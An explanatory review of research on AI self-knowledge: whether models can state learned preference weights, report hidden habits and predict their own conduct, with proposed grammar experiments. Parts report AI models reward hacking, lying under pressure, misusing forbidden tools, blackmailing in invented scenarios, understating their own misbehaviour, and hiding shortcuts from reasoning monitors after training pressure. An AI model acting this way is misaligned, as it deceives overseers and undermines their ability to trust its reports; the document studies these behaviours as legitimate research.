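After training, the researchers show the model new pairs of hotels and record the probability it gives to each answer. They then look for the five weights that best explain these probabilities, using a standard method called logistic regression:

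P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅))

Here each d is a difference from the fourth column of the table, and each w is a weight to estimate. The researchers ask the model for its weights 24 times in new conversations and average the answers. Suppose they do this early in training and again later, and the weights estimated from the model's choices are the same both times.

| Attribute | Secret weight | Estimated from choices | Early report | Later report |
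|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 50 | 45 | −60 | 60 |
| Room size | −20 | −25 | 40 | 30 |
| Guest rating | 30 | 35 | 75 | 10 |
| Noise | −100 | −100 | −70 | −80 |
| Age | 70 | 60 | −30 | 25 |

The early report describes what most travellers want: a central, spacious, well-rated, quiet and new hotel. Its correlation with the weights in the model's choices is 0.25, and most of that comes from noise, which Prometheus also dislikes. The later report correctly says that he prefers old hotels far from the centre. Its correlation is 0.83, even though it still has the wrong sign for room size.

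### Reports that improve after choices

The correlations in this example match the averages that Atkinson and colleagues found for 100 characters. They trained the model only to choose, not to report, and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. At checkpoint 1,000, the weights in its choices already correlated with the secret weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

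At the first of these checkpoints, the model could apply a rule that it could not state, much like a speaker who can form plurals but cannot say how. The prompt named all five attributes and the model only had to put a number next to each, so missing vocabulary does not explain the failure. The model later reported the rule quite accurately, so the rule was not too complicated to put into words either.

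Only the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its weights accurately, although every model's choices reached a correlation of about 0.9 with the secret weights. Before this training, every model except the smallest gave reports that matched its choices better than chance, and the match was stronger in larger models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense guided both the reports and the choices. Training then made the choices follow random weights instead.

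In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, faithfulness fell below zero. When a model's choices favoured quiet machines, its reports tended to favour noisy ones. This suggests that training affected the reports but pushed them in the wrong direction, which is stranger than a score of zero, which would suggest that the reports were unrelated to the choices. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain this, but they speculate that these models store the weights only in a form that produces bad reports.

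The delay between choosing and reporting does not occur in every model. The researchers also trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models with 15 combinations of settings. Only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, produced both good choices and good reports in any run. In that model's runs, choices and reports either improved together or the reports stayed poor. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B itself reason in writing before answering, its reports remained fairly accurate throughout training, although this comparison covered only one run.

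### Where the model stores the rule

To find out what had changed between the two Qwen checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another and noted when the model's choices and reports stopped reflecting the secret weights. This happened five or six layers earlier in the checkpoint with accurate reports. The information about preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

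Their experiments with a 40-layer model, which reported its weights much better when they trained only its early layers, support this interpretation. To test whether training fewer layers helped simply because it left fewer numbers to adjust, the researchers kept the early layers fixed and trained the later ones. Faithfulness was then about zero or negative in every version, so the position of the trained layers mattered, not just their number.

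Wang and colleagues found something similar with arithmetic. They trained Gemma on inputs and outputs of functions such as 3x + 2, each given a meaningless name, and asked it to describe the function. Gemma almost always failed when they trained adapters in all its layers, but usually succeeded when they trained an adapter in a single early layer. They think the larger set of adapters may have fitted the training examples too closely, which would explain the result without assuming that a rule is more accessible in some layers than in others. That explanation works less well for the 40-layer Qwen model, which was bad at reporting rules even when the researchers trained only a few of its last layers.

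Of the four explanations of why speakers cannot state their rules, these results best fit the one in which the part that talks cannot access the rule. But a model can be unable to report a rule at one point in training and able to report it later, when the weights that encode it are in earlier layers. This suggests that the barrier depends on how a particular model learned and is not inherent in having a tacit rule. Nobody knows why further training moved the rule to earlier layers in Qwen3-32B.

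### Comparing the parts behind choices and reports

If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce a choice should also help produce the report. Atkinson and colleagues tested this without having to read the reports, using attribution patching, which quickly estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output.

They first created a pair of models for each of a number of new characters by training one small adapter on top of the checkpoint that reported badly and an identical one on top of the checkpoint that reported well. They kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the second gave faithful reports. Then they gradually turned up each adapter from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its parts changed the model's output, once for choices and once for reports.

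This gives two lists of scores for each model, which the researchers compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ...) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + ...) × √(b₁² + b₂² + ...))

Suppose an adapter has only three parts, early, middle and late, and their scores for reports are 1, 4 and 1. If their scores for choices are 1, 4 and 2, the similarity is 0.98, because the middle part has the highest score in both tasks. If their scores for choices are 0, 1 and 4, the similarity falls to 0.46.

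The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 of 64 was the most important for both reports and choices. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 was still the most important for reports, but layer 49 was the most important for choices. So the unfaithful models computed their reports at the same layer as the faithful ones, but the new preferences affected their choices too late to inform those reports.

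The scores are only estimates, so the researchers also kept the adapter parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect, which is more direct evidence that they use the same parts for both tasks.

However, all the faithful models in this comparison were built on one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on another that had less training. Some of the difference in similarity could therefore come from training rather than faithfulness. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 100 characters within the less trained checkpoint. Characters with more faithful reports tended to have higher similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

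The method also cannot show whether any one model's report is grounded, because the two groups' scores overlap. A faithful model with a low score might have given a correct report that is not grounded, like a person who correctly guesses her own motive.

The rules in these experiments are much simpler than those of a language. Each is a weighted sum of five attributes named in the prompt, and the models learned it through adapters rather than during their original training. A weighted sum is also only one way to combine attributes, and the people Morris and colleagues tested were much worse at identifying how they combined attributes than at reporting the weights. Nobody asked the models which method they used. The results show that a model can report a rule without having been trained to report rules, but they don't show how often it can do this for rules it learned from ordinary text.

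### Training models to report their habits

Other researchers have tried to make models report whatever they have learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home or making mistakes only when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter that could be added to any of these copies to make it describe its habit. The adapter also worked on many models it had not been trained on.

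With such an adapter, Qwen3 models correctly described habits left out of the adapter's training 37.7% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 77.3% at 14 billion. Without it, they did so less than 10% of the time at every size. Larger models gained more from the adapter, but without it, models of up to 14 billion parameters did not improve with size. Atkinson and colleagues likewise found that models of up to 14 billion parameters reported badly when all their layers were trained.

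Describing individual habits is still easier for a model than describing the rule that unites them. One model had learned dozens of odd habits because a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, gave them high scores. With the adapter, its answers acknowledged 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it. But they never mentioned the rule behind all the habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

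Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that the general adapter is unreliable. It always detected a model's habit of inserting French phrases into its answers, but it never detected a similar model's habit of switching to French altogether. When it missed a habit, it usually made the model report one that it did not have.

Their alternative, published in July 2026, is to train a separate adapter for each model:

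1. They compare the model's internal activity on the examples that taught it the habit with its activity on ordinary prompts. The difference gives a direction that represents the habit.
2. They train an adapter that keeps the model's activity close to this direction while it answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?"
3. They add a second constraint that keeps the model writing ordinary English, because otherwise it may start answering in French instead of mentioning that it does so.

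They tested this on seven models with hidden habits and one without. On average, at least one of five attempts gave a correct description for 66% of their questions, compared with 39% for the general adapter. The share of answers that described a made-up habit fell from 59% to 29%.

The researchers use the training examples to find the direction, so they checked whether the adapter was simply giving the model the answer. They applied the method at five points while a model was learning to switch to French. Before the model switched reliably, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct report, even though the researchers used the same examples. Afterward, more than half did. The reports therefore depend on what the model has learned and not only on the examples. But the method forces the habit into the model's activity as it answers, so it shows only what the model could report with help.

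Even with this help, the models usually report the habit without the condition that triggers it. The model that switches to French does so only when a rare marker appears in the prompt. It may correctly report the switch but wrongly say that it happens when someone greets it in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński count such a report as correct because they score only the habit. By that standard, a speaker who said "I add a sound to the end of the noun" would have stated the rule for the English plural, though most of that rule concerns when to add s, z or iz.

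## Whether a model's self-description is about that model

Besides the rules they are trained to follow, models have tendencies that nobody planned, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, or misusing a tool under pressure. To check what a model says about these tendencies, researchers must measure its behaviour. A large study from September 2026 found that models' descriptions of their own conduct fit other models about as well as the models that gave them, and that these descriptions tend to describe good behaviour.

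### Predicting one's own conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Each evaluation puts a model in one kind of situation many times and records what it does.

| Evaluation | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Correct answers that the model gave up after a user disagreed |
| Capability | Correct answers to exam questions |
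| Reward hacking | Answers the model believed wrong but chose because they earned more points |
| DiscrimEval | Differences between demographic groups in favourable decisions, such as loans |
| PropensityBench | Uses of a forbidden tool under growing pressure |
| MASK | Lies under pressure about things the model believed |
| τ² policy | Forbidden actions by an airline's booking agent when a customer insisted |
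| τ² transfer | Customers whom the same agent passed to a human |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, in invented scenarios |

They tested six small or medium-sized models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each larger model both with and without written reasoning, which makes twelve entries in total, from six labs.

In the sycophancy test, for example, the researchers asked a model 20 questions in each of many exam subjects. After each answer, a simulated user insisted that a different option was right. The model's rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandoned. Separately, the researchers described this situation to the model and asked in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer.

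Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. Suppose a model gives way in 20%, 40% and 60% of cases in three subjects, and predicts 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in step with the rates, although they are too low by 30 points on average. They therefore measured the average error separately. A model that gives the same prediction for every subject scores zero on correlation, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the sycophancy test, where it predicted that it would never give way.

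The researchers chose their question wordings using one part of the data and wrote down what they expected to find in the rest, which they scored only once. This makes it unlikely that they picked out favourable results afterwards.

### Taking the model out of the question

AI assistants resemble one another, so a model could predict its own behaviour fairly well without knowing anything specific to itself. To test for this, Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also compared each model's behaviour with other models' answers about themselves. The table shows average correlations with the model's measured behaviour.

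| What the models saw | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

When the models were given only a description, their self-reports were almost worthless. Showing them the exact items helped (+0.24), but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well (+0.28), since the difference is not statistically significant.

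The figure of +0.35 comes from the average of many models' answers, which is usually less noisy than a single answer, so a fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. A model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of the other models. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better than any of these answers did, with a correlation of +0.53.

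Seeing records of their own past behaviour did not give models an advantage in predicting themselves either. When the researchers showed models their measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28. Sonnet 4 might be a better analyst, so the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's records. They predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted the other models' behaviour.

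One early result looked more like self-knowledge. When the researchers showed models exam questions and asked how well a named model would do, the predictions fitted the answering model's performance (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model partly works through a question as it reads it, so its own difficulties affect its prediction whichever model it is asked about. It would then have some private information about itself but be unable to recognise that information as its own. The self-advantage on these exam questions also nearly disappeared in the final test.

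Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them, larger models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than smaller models' did. The uncertainty ranges from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with size is still possible.

### How much is specific to one model

A model can show privileged access only where it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of its behaviour is specific to it:

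specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation a perfect prediction could reach with the measured rates. c is below 1 because the measured rates are rough estimates from a limited number of trials. If r is 0.90 and c is 0.92, the specific share is about 0.04.

That is roughly the share for exam questions, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. Perfect self-knowledge would hardly improve a model's predictions there beyond what it could predict from knowing which subjects are hard for AI. Failing to find privileged access on such a test is therefore very little evidence that models lack it, and the same is true for twin models whose preferences almost never differ. The failure is stronger evidence where the share is large. The table compares predictions from models that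 had seen the test items.

| Evaluation | Specific share | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ² policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| τ² transfer | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Capability | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.62 |

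In the two airline tests, models predicted themselves slightly better than they predicted AI agents in general. But other models' answers predicted a model's behavior about as well as its own answers did, or better, and each of these correlations rests on only seven situations. The models also saw only the start of a long conversation, so their errors may come from not foreseeing how it would go rather than from a lack of self-knowledge.

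DiscrimEval is the best test of the nine because models differ a good deal in their biases, each decision takes a single reply, and there were 33 comparisons to predict. Asking a model about itself gave the same correlation as asking it about AI agents in general. However, models' predictions about themselves explained a little of their behaviour that the average of other models did not. That could be a trace of self-knowledge, or it could come from details in the test items that the other models had handled differently.

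The shares are rough, and Blandfort and Pawar use them to rank the evaluations rather than as exact quantities. The shares are also upper limits, because a model may have a stable peculiarity that it cannot report.

### Errors towards the approved answer

The one consistent effect of naming the model in the question was to lower the predicted rates in the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Models that had seen only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they had seen the test items, the difference was 9 points. The next table shows how far the predictions from descriptions were from the measured rates, in percentage points.

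| Evaluation | Error in answers about itself | Error in answers about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| τ² policy | −12 | −5 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| Capability | −8 | −15 |

On exam questions, where a high rate is good, models instead rated themselves above AI agents in general. So they were not just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

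A more flattering answer can be more accurate. In the reward-hacking test, models were nearly right about their own average rate and much too pessimistic about AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, the typical size of the error was 25 points for answers about the model itself and 27 points for answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general because the answers are less biased, but they are less biased partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

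The bias may come from models answering questions about themselves with statements of policy. In a check on the smaller models, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was about a typical AI assistant. The researchers think the zeros mean "I would not", whereas a model asked what assistants do estimates a frequency. Describing the bad behaviour more plainly made the denials stronger. When the researchers explained that the reward-hacking test counted wrong answers chosen for points, one small Gemini model lowered its average prediction from 75% to zero.

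Labov and Trudgill found that people's reports about their own speech lean towards the forms they value. The models' reports similarly moved towards the conduct their developers approve of, and different models made nearly the same errors, as we would expect if they had all learned the same norm.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know how they behave but hide it, as a person might out of embarrassment. They used a technique from surveys of sensitive subjects. They gave six models lists of behaviours and asked only how many of them the model would do, so that a model never had to admit to a particular one. They then compared the answers for lists with and without the bad behaviour. The resulting estimates did not correlate with the models' actual behaviour, so the models probably had little accurate self-knowledge to hide, although the researchers do not completely rule out deliberate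 misreporting.

### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on measurements of their own behaviour, using yes-or-no questions about what a model would do. Each training example showed a few similar questions and asked how many times out of 100 the model would answer yes. The correct reply was the measured rate.

After training, all four models predicted their own behaviour better on kinds of question left out of the training. But the training also changed how they answered the questions. Gemma-4-31B changed little, so its new self-description was still nearly right. Llama 3.3 70B changed about five times as much, and the researchers say it was partly describing how it behaved before the training. They could measure the models' behaviour again and repeat the training, but each round may change that behaviour again.

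The improvement also did not carry over to other kinds of self-prediction. The researchers trained models on Binder and colleagues' task, in which a model predicts a feature of its own next reply. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its predictions of how it would behave in the main evaluations hardly improved, with the correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19.

Their explanation, which they have not tested, is that a model computes its next reply while reading the prompt, so training only needs to connect the answer to information that is already there. But the model does not need to represent how often it gives way to users across a whole subject when it is answering any one question.

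If they are right, their results are weaker evidence about rules than they first appear. A rate describes what a model does over many occasions and need not correspond to any rule it follows. By contrast, the weights that Atkinson and colleagues trained into their models affect every choice, and some of those models could report them. Similarly, a person who can say she dislikes noisy hotels may have no idea how often she has chosen one. Nobody has given people the same tests, so we do not know whether they would predict their own rates better than a stranger could.

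### Ratings of internal states

A model might do better when asked about its current state, because it does not have to summarise many occasions. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested this in *Don't Ask* with eight models of between 1 and 27 billion parameters. During conversations with a simulated user, they asked each model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with measurements from probes, which track directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to qualities such as happy or sad writing. They take no position on whether the models feel anything.

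The ratings were only weakly related to what the probes had measured just before the question. Where there was a reliable positive relationship, that measurement explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while a measurement at the start of the answer explained 13.6%. The question had greatly altered the internal activity. A neutral question about the length of the last reply altered it just as much, so the mention of feelings was not the cause.

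The researchers then pushed the model's internal activity along the direction for a state and asked for the rating again. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The reports were therefore partly grounded in the model's internal state, but mostly in its state after the question arrived. The measurement at the start of the answer may also have picked up the number the model was about to give, which would make the relationship look closer than it is.

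The ratings also did not clearly separate one state from another, or the model from the user. A model's rating of one state was usually more closely related to the probe for some other state than to the probe for that state. When a model rated itself highly, it tended to rate the user highly too. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings were no more specific to the state being rated. This agrees with what Blandfort and Pawar found for conduct, although these models were all fairly small.

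### Where self-descriptions come from

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from the text used at the start of training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced one common self-description, "as an AI language model", to a later stage by counting how often it occurs in several sets of training texts. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, which was collected before chatbot conversations were common, and occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection. It occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example dialogues chosen to turn the OLMo 2 model into an assistant.

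The finished OLMo 2 assistant described itself differently depending on the request. It answered no 23 times out of 25 when asked whether it was conscious, but yes 19 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of the 25 entries had no AI content. The entries typically described a human day, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning.

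Šekrst concludes that a model's trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious, because neither depends on the state it describes. The same reasoning applies to a model that says it would never misuse a tool, if it learned the sentence from examples of what assistants should say. However, her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and consciousness is an unusual topic because nobody can check the answer, whereas researchers can count how often a model misuses a tool.

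The two accounts are compatible. More recent models were trained on far more text about chatbots than the Pile contained, and the example dialogues could teach a model to apply that text's descriptions to itself.

### Character documents as norms

Some developers also write down how they want a model to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that explains how its Claude models should act and why, and the company uses it in training. Such a document resembles the norms that Lévi-Strauss considered poor descriptions of a practice. A model that described itself by repeating the document would make the kind of errors that Blandfort and Pawar found, because it would report how its developer wants it to act rather than how it does act.

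Their results do not show that character documents cause these errors. Every model they tested, from six labs, flatly denied that it would use the forbidden tools in PropensityBench, so the denial does not depend on any one company's document. But a document can make a self-report harder to interpret. Šekrst points out that Anthropic's constitution asks the model to remain uncertain about whether it is conscious. A Claude model that says it is uncertain is doing what the document asks, so we learn little about whether it has examined anything.

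The comparison with norms is limited because these documents can also change what a model does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Most people ignore a teacher's rule about prepositions, which is partly why it describes English badly, but a developer can keep training a model until it mostly follows the document.

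A model trained this way could describe itself correctly by reciting the document, much as it could state a grammar rule from a textbook. The description would be wrong only where the training had failed to change the model's behavior.

### Training on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model says while leaving its behavior the same or making it worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this seems to have happened. The training put direct pressure on the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Google examined how this affected the model's use of shortcuts, ways of getting a high score without properly solving the problem.

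Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

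Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Written reasoning about one problem differs from an answer to a general question about conduct, but developers reward and penalise both. A model that loses points for admitting to bad behaviour can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer admitting it.

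## Experiments that would separate the explanations

A language model may misstate a rule because it cannot access the rule, because the rule is hard to put into words, or because it does not have the rule at all. A correct statement may come from a book or from the examples that taught the model the rule. Five kinds of experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers have run parts of them, mostly with choices, habits and single concepts rather than grammar.

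### An invented grammar for people and models

If a grammar is invented, a learner cannot recite its rules from a textbook. But it can still work out a rule afterwards from the examples it remembers, as any outsider could, without knowing which rule it has been applying. Researchers can prevent this by choosing examples that fit two different rules, so that only the learner's behaviour shows which one it adopted.

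Suppose every noun in an invented language has two syllables and uses only the vowels a, i and u. The plural ending is *-ne* or *-ko*. Two rules could govern the choice:

- **Final u:** add *-ne* if the noun ends in u, and otherwise *-ko*.
- **Any u:** add *-ne* if the noun has a u anywhere, and otherwise *-ko*.

| Noun | Plural under "final u" | Plural under "any u" | When learners meet such nouns |
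|---|---|---|---|
| gilu | gilune | gilune | training and test |
| mudu | mudune | mudune | training and test |
| bapi | bapiko | bapiko | training and test |
| tima | timako | timako | training and test |
| nupa | nupako | nupane | test only |
| guti | gutiko | gutine | test only |

The rules give different results for only two of the nine possible vowel patterns, u–a and u–i. Only nouns with these patterns can show which rule a model follows, and the researchers leave them out of the training.

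People would learn from pictures with singular and plural labels. Models would learn by fine-tuning, because a model with the examples in its prompt could simply reread them. Copies of a model trained with different random seeds would count as separate learners. The researchers would then run three tests:

1. **Applying:** the learner gives the plurals of new nouns, including diagnostic ones.
2. **Judging:** the learner chooses between forms such as *nupako* and *nupane*.
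3. **Stating:** the learner describes the rule in its own words, and later picks one of the two written rules.

Half the learners should state the rule before they meet any diagnostic nouns, so they cannot infer it from their own answers. Models should get each test in a new conversation.

A statement is faithful if it gives the rule that the learner applies to most diagnostic nouns. But simply counting faithful statements would be misleading. Suppose 70 of 100 learners follow "final u" and 30 follow "any u". If all 100 state "final u", 70% are right, although none of their statements depends on the rule they follow. The researchers should therefore score the two groups separately and average the results:

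(100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50%

Someone who knows only the training examples cannot expect to beat 50%, however good they are at finding patterns. If nearly all the learners adopt the same rule, the researchers need a different pair of rules.

To test whether complexity matters, they would also teach a complicated grammar in which each sound in a noun adds or subtracts points, and the noun takes *-ne* if the total is above zero. Two sets of points would give the same result for all but a few nouns. The following percentages are invented to illustrate what each explanation of speakers' failure predicts.

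| Explanation | Diagnostic endings that follow the learner's main rule | Judgments that match that rule | Simple rule, own words | Simple rule, choice of two | Complicated rule, choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule is closed to the part that talks | 95 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Words do not capture the rule | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 55 |
| The learner lacks vocabulary and practice | 95 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 85 |
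| There is no single rule | 65 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nothing prevents a report | 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 90 |

If models fail as speakers do, their scores should fit the same row as people's. But people may not all fit one row, since some of Moreton and Pertsova's participants found a rule by testing guesses and others picked up a feeling for the words.

A high score for choosing between the written rules would not prove direct access. A learner could silently try out *nupa*, notice that *nupako* seems right and pick the rule that fits. Researchers could make this harder by requiring quick answers from people and forbidding models to reason in writing, but a model might still try out words internally.

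The closest existing experiments are in Ma and Xu's *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), which adapted three studies of human learners for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. In one experiment, the models read short passages containing nine invented nouns. Some of the nouns took the regular plural ending *-ka*, and others had their own endings. The models then gave plurals for new nouns and explained how they had decided.

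| Learner | Used *-ka* after 5 regular and 4 irregular nouns | Used *-ka* after 3 regular and 6 irregular nouns | Runs that named *-ka* as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the original study | 65% | 52% | not compared |
| o3-mini | 76% | 57% | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% | 0 of 30 |

o3-mini resembled adults in how it used *-ka*, and it could often name the ending. GPT-4o used *-ka* less and never correctly identified it as the regular ending.

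Another of the studies found a pattern of abilities unlike that of human speakers. The models read 24 sentences of an invented language in which each of two kinds of marker word went with its own kind of content word. When asked to judge whether 96 sentences were grammatical, o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, including grammatical ones, yet it could correct almost all the ungrammatical ones by copying the examples. In several runs, it wrote that it had no general rule and had only looked for matches.

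In the last study, both models got better at recognising strings from two artificial grammars as they received feedback, and both did better with the simpler grammar, as people do. But people answered multiple-choice questions about the grammar while the models answered open ones, so their scores are not comparable.

Ma and Xu put the training examples in the prompt and asked for explanations in the same conversation. The models could reread the examples and their own answers, so a correct explanation need not have come from an internal rule. The regular ending was also *-ka* for every learner, so the study could not show whether a model was reporting its own rule or describing the examples.

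Other researchers have run separate parts of the design. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of teaching models invented formal grammars, using test strings from inside and outside each language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) instead gives models the rules of an invented language and asks them to write a twenty-sentence story in it. This task would be a useful control, because a model that cannot follow a rule it has just read may not understand the description.

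A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) uses betting as a measure that falls between judging strings and stating the rules. In the human study it imitates, people who had learned an artificial grammar without noticing judged strings better than chance, but they did not bet more when their judgments were right. They did after the researchers told them the rules. The paper simulates this difference by training small networks for either 3 or 12 rounds. The simulation does not test what a network can report, because more training is not equivalent to being told the rules.

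No published study appears to have taught people and models the same ambiguous grammar and then checked whether each learner states the rule it adopted.

### Training without discussion of grammar

A model that states the rule for English plurals may have learned the statement from grammar books. Researchers could test this by training three models from scratch. They would train the first on ordinary text. For the second, they would remove grammar books, style guides, language lessons and arguments about usage from that text. For the third, they would instead remove the same amount of writing about another subject, such as cookery, to control for the loss of text.

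All three models should be able to apply English grammar, and the researchers would check this with minimal pairs. Asking the second model to state a rule is harder, because it would not know words like *plural* and *consonant*. The researchers could teach it these words using descriptions of an invented language and then ask it about English plurals. The descriptions would not give it any information about English.

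If the second model follows the rules but still cannot state them, ordinary models probably learn to state them from books. If it can state them after the vocabulary lesson, missing vocabulary was the obstacle, although the model might have worked out the rules from English examples it remembers. If it can no longer follow the rules, the filter removed too much and the test fails.

Testing the same models could also show whether judging sentences depends on reading about grammar. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) says that base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants, reveal their grammar through probabilities but seem unable to judge sentences when asked. It leaves open how judging language and using it are causally related. Small models trained for this experiment might also fail because of the question's format, as Hu and Frank found,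 so the comparison with the cookery model is essential.

No published study appears to have removed discussion of grammar from a model's training text, but linguists have removed particular constructions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtering out all sentences with subjects like "a sketch of lights", then testing whether the model still prefers "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". This shows whether a model can extend a rule to a construction missing from its training text, but not where it learned to describe the rule.

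These studies also show how difficult filtering is. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), researchers removed sentences with words such as *himself* after at least two other nouns or pronouns, which was only 0.067% of the sentences in a 100-million-word collection. Missing even a small number of such sentences could therefore leave much of the evidence in place. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that a filter for agreement between words like *those* and their nouns had missed "those products" because *products* was not on its list of nouns. Discussion of grammar would be even harder to filter out, since people correct each other's English in novels, emails and forum posts.

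Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered out most discussion of AI on a much larger scale. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with and without this filtering. The filter flagged 9.3% of the text, which they replaced with other text from the same collection. They then described situations to each model and asked what it would do as an AI assistant. In one, the model could build a successor that shared its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to the model's own goals.

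The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the filtered model 31%. On questions from a separate set of sources, the rates were 40% and 22%. So writing about AI affects how a model answers as an AI. Tice and colleagues treat the answers as measures of behaviour, but choosing an option in a described situation is also close to a self-report. Their experiment did not compare the answers with what the models do when actually in such a situation.

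People have proposed the same kind of experiment for consciousness. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) recounts a question that OpenAI's Sam Altman attributed to his former colleague Ilya Sutskever, who asked whether something like consciousness would emerge in a model whose training text never mentioned it. *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a meaningful test would cost $3 million to $30 million in computing. One commenter had already trained models of about 3 billion parameters but was still struggling to make the filters reliable. Another objected that the model would not understand the question if its training text were thoroughly filtered, and that otherwise the test would reveal only where the filter had failed.

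Grammar is a better subject for such a test because researchers can check whether a model's statement about plurals is true. They can also ask about plurals in plain words, such as "What changes at the end of a word when there is more than one of something?"

### Changing the rule inside the model

If a report is grounded, changing the rule inside the model should change the report. The researchers must ask for the rule before the model has produced any plurals, because a model that has already written *nupane* can read its own answer and infer that it follows "any u".

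Researchers could begin with two copies of the same model, one that follows "final u" and one that follows "any u". They would use attribution patching to find the parts responsible for the choice of ending, then move those parts from one copy to the other. If both the plurals and the stated rule change, the report is grounded. If only the plurals change, either the parts that produce the statement have no access to the rule, or the statement comes from somewhere else. If only the statement changes, the researchers have changed what the model says about itself but not the rule it follows.

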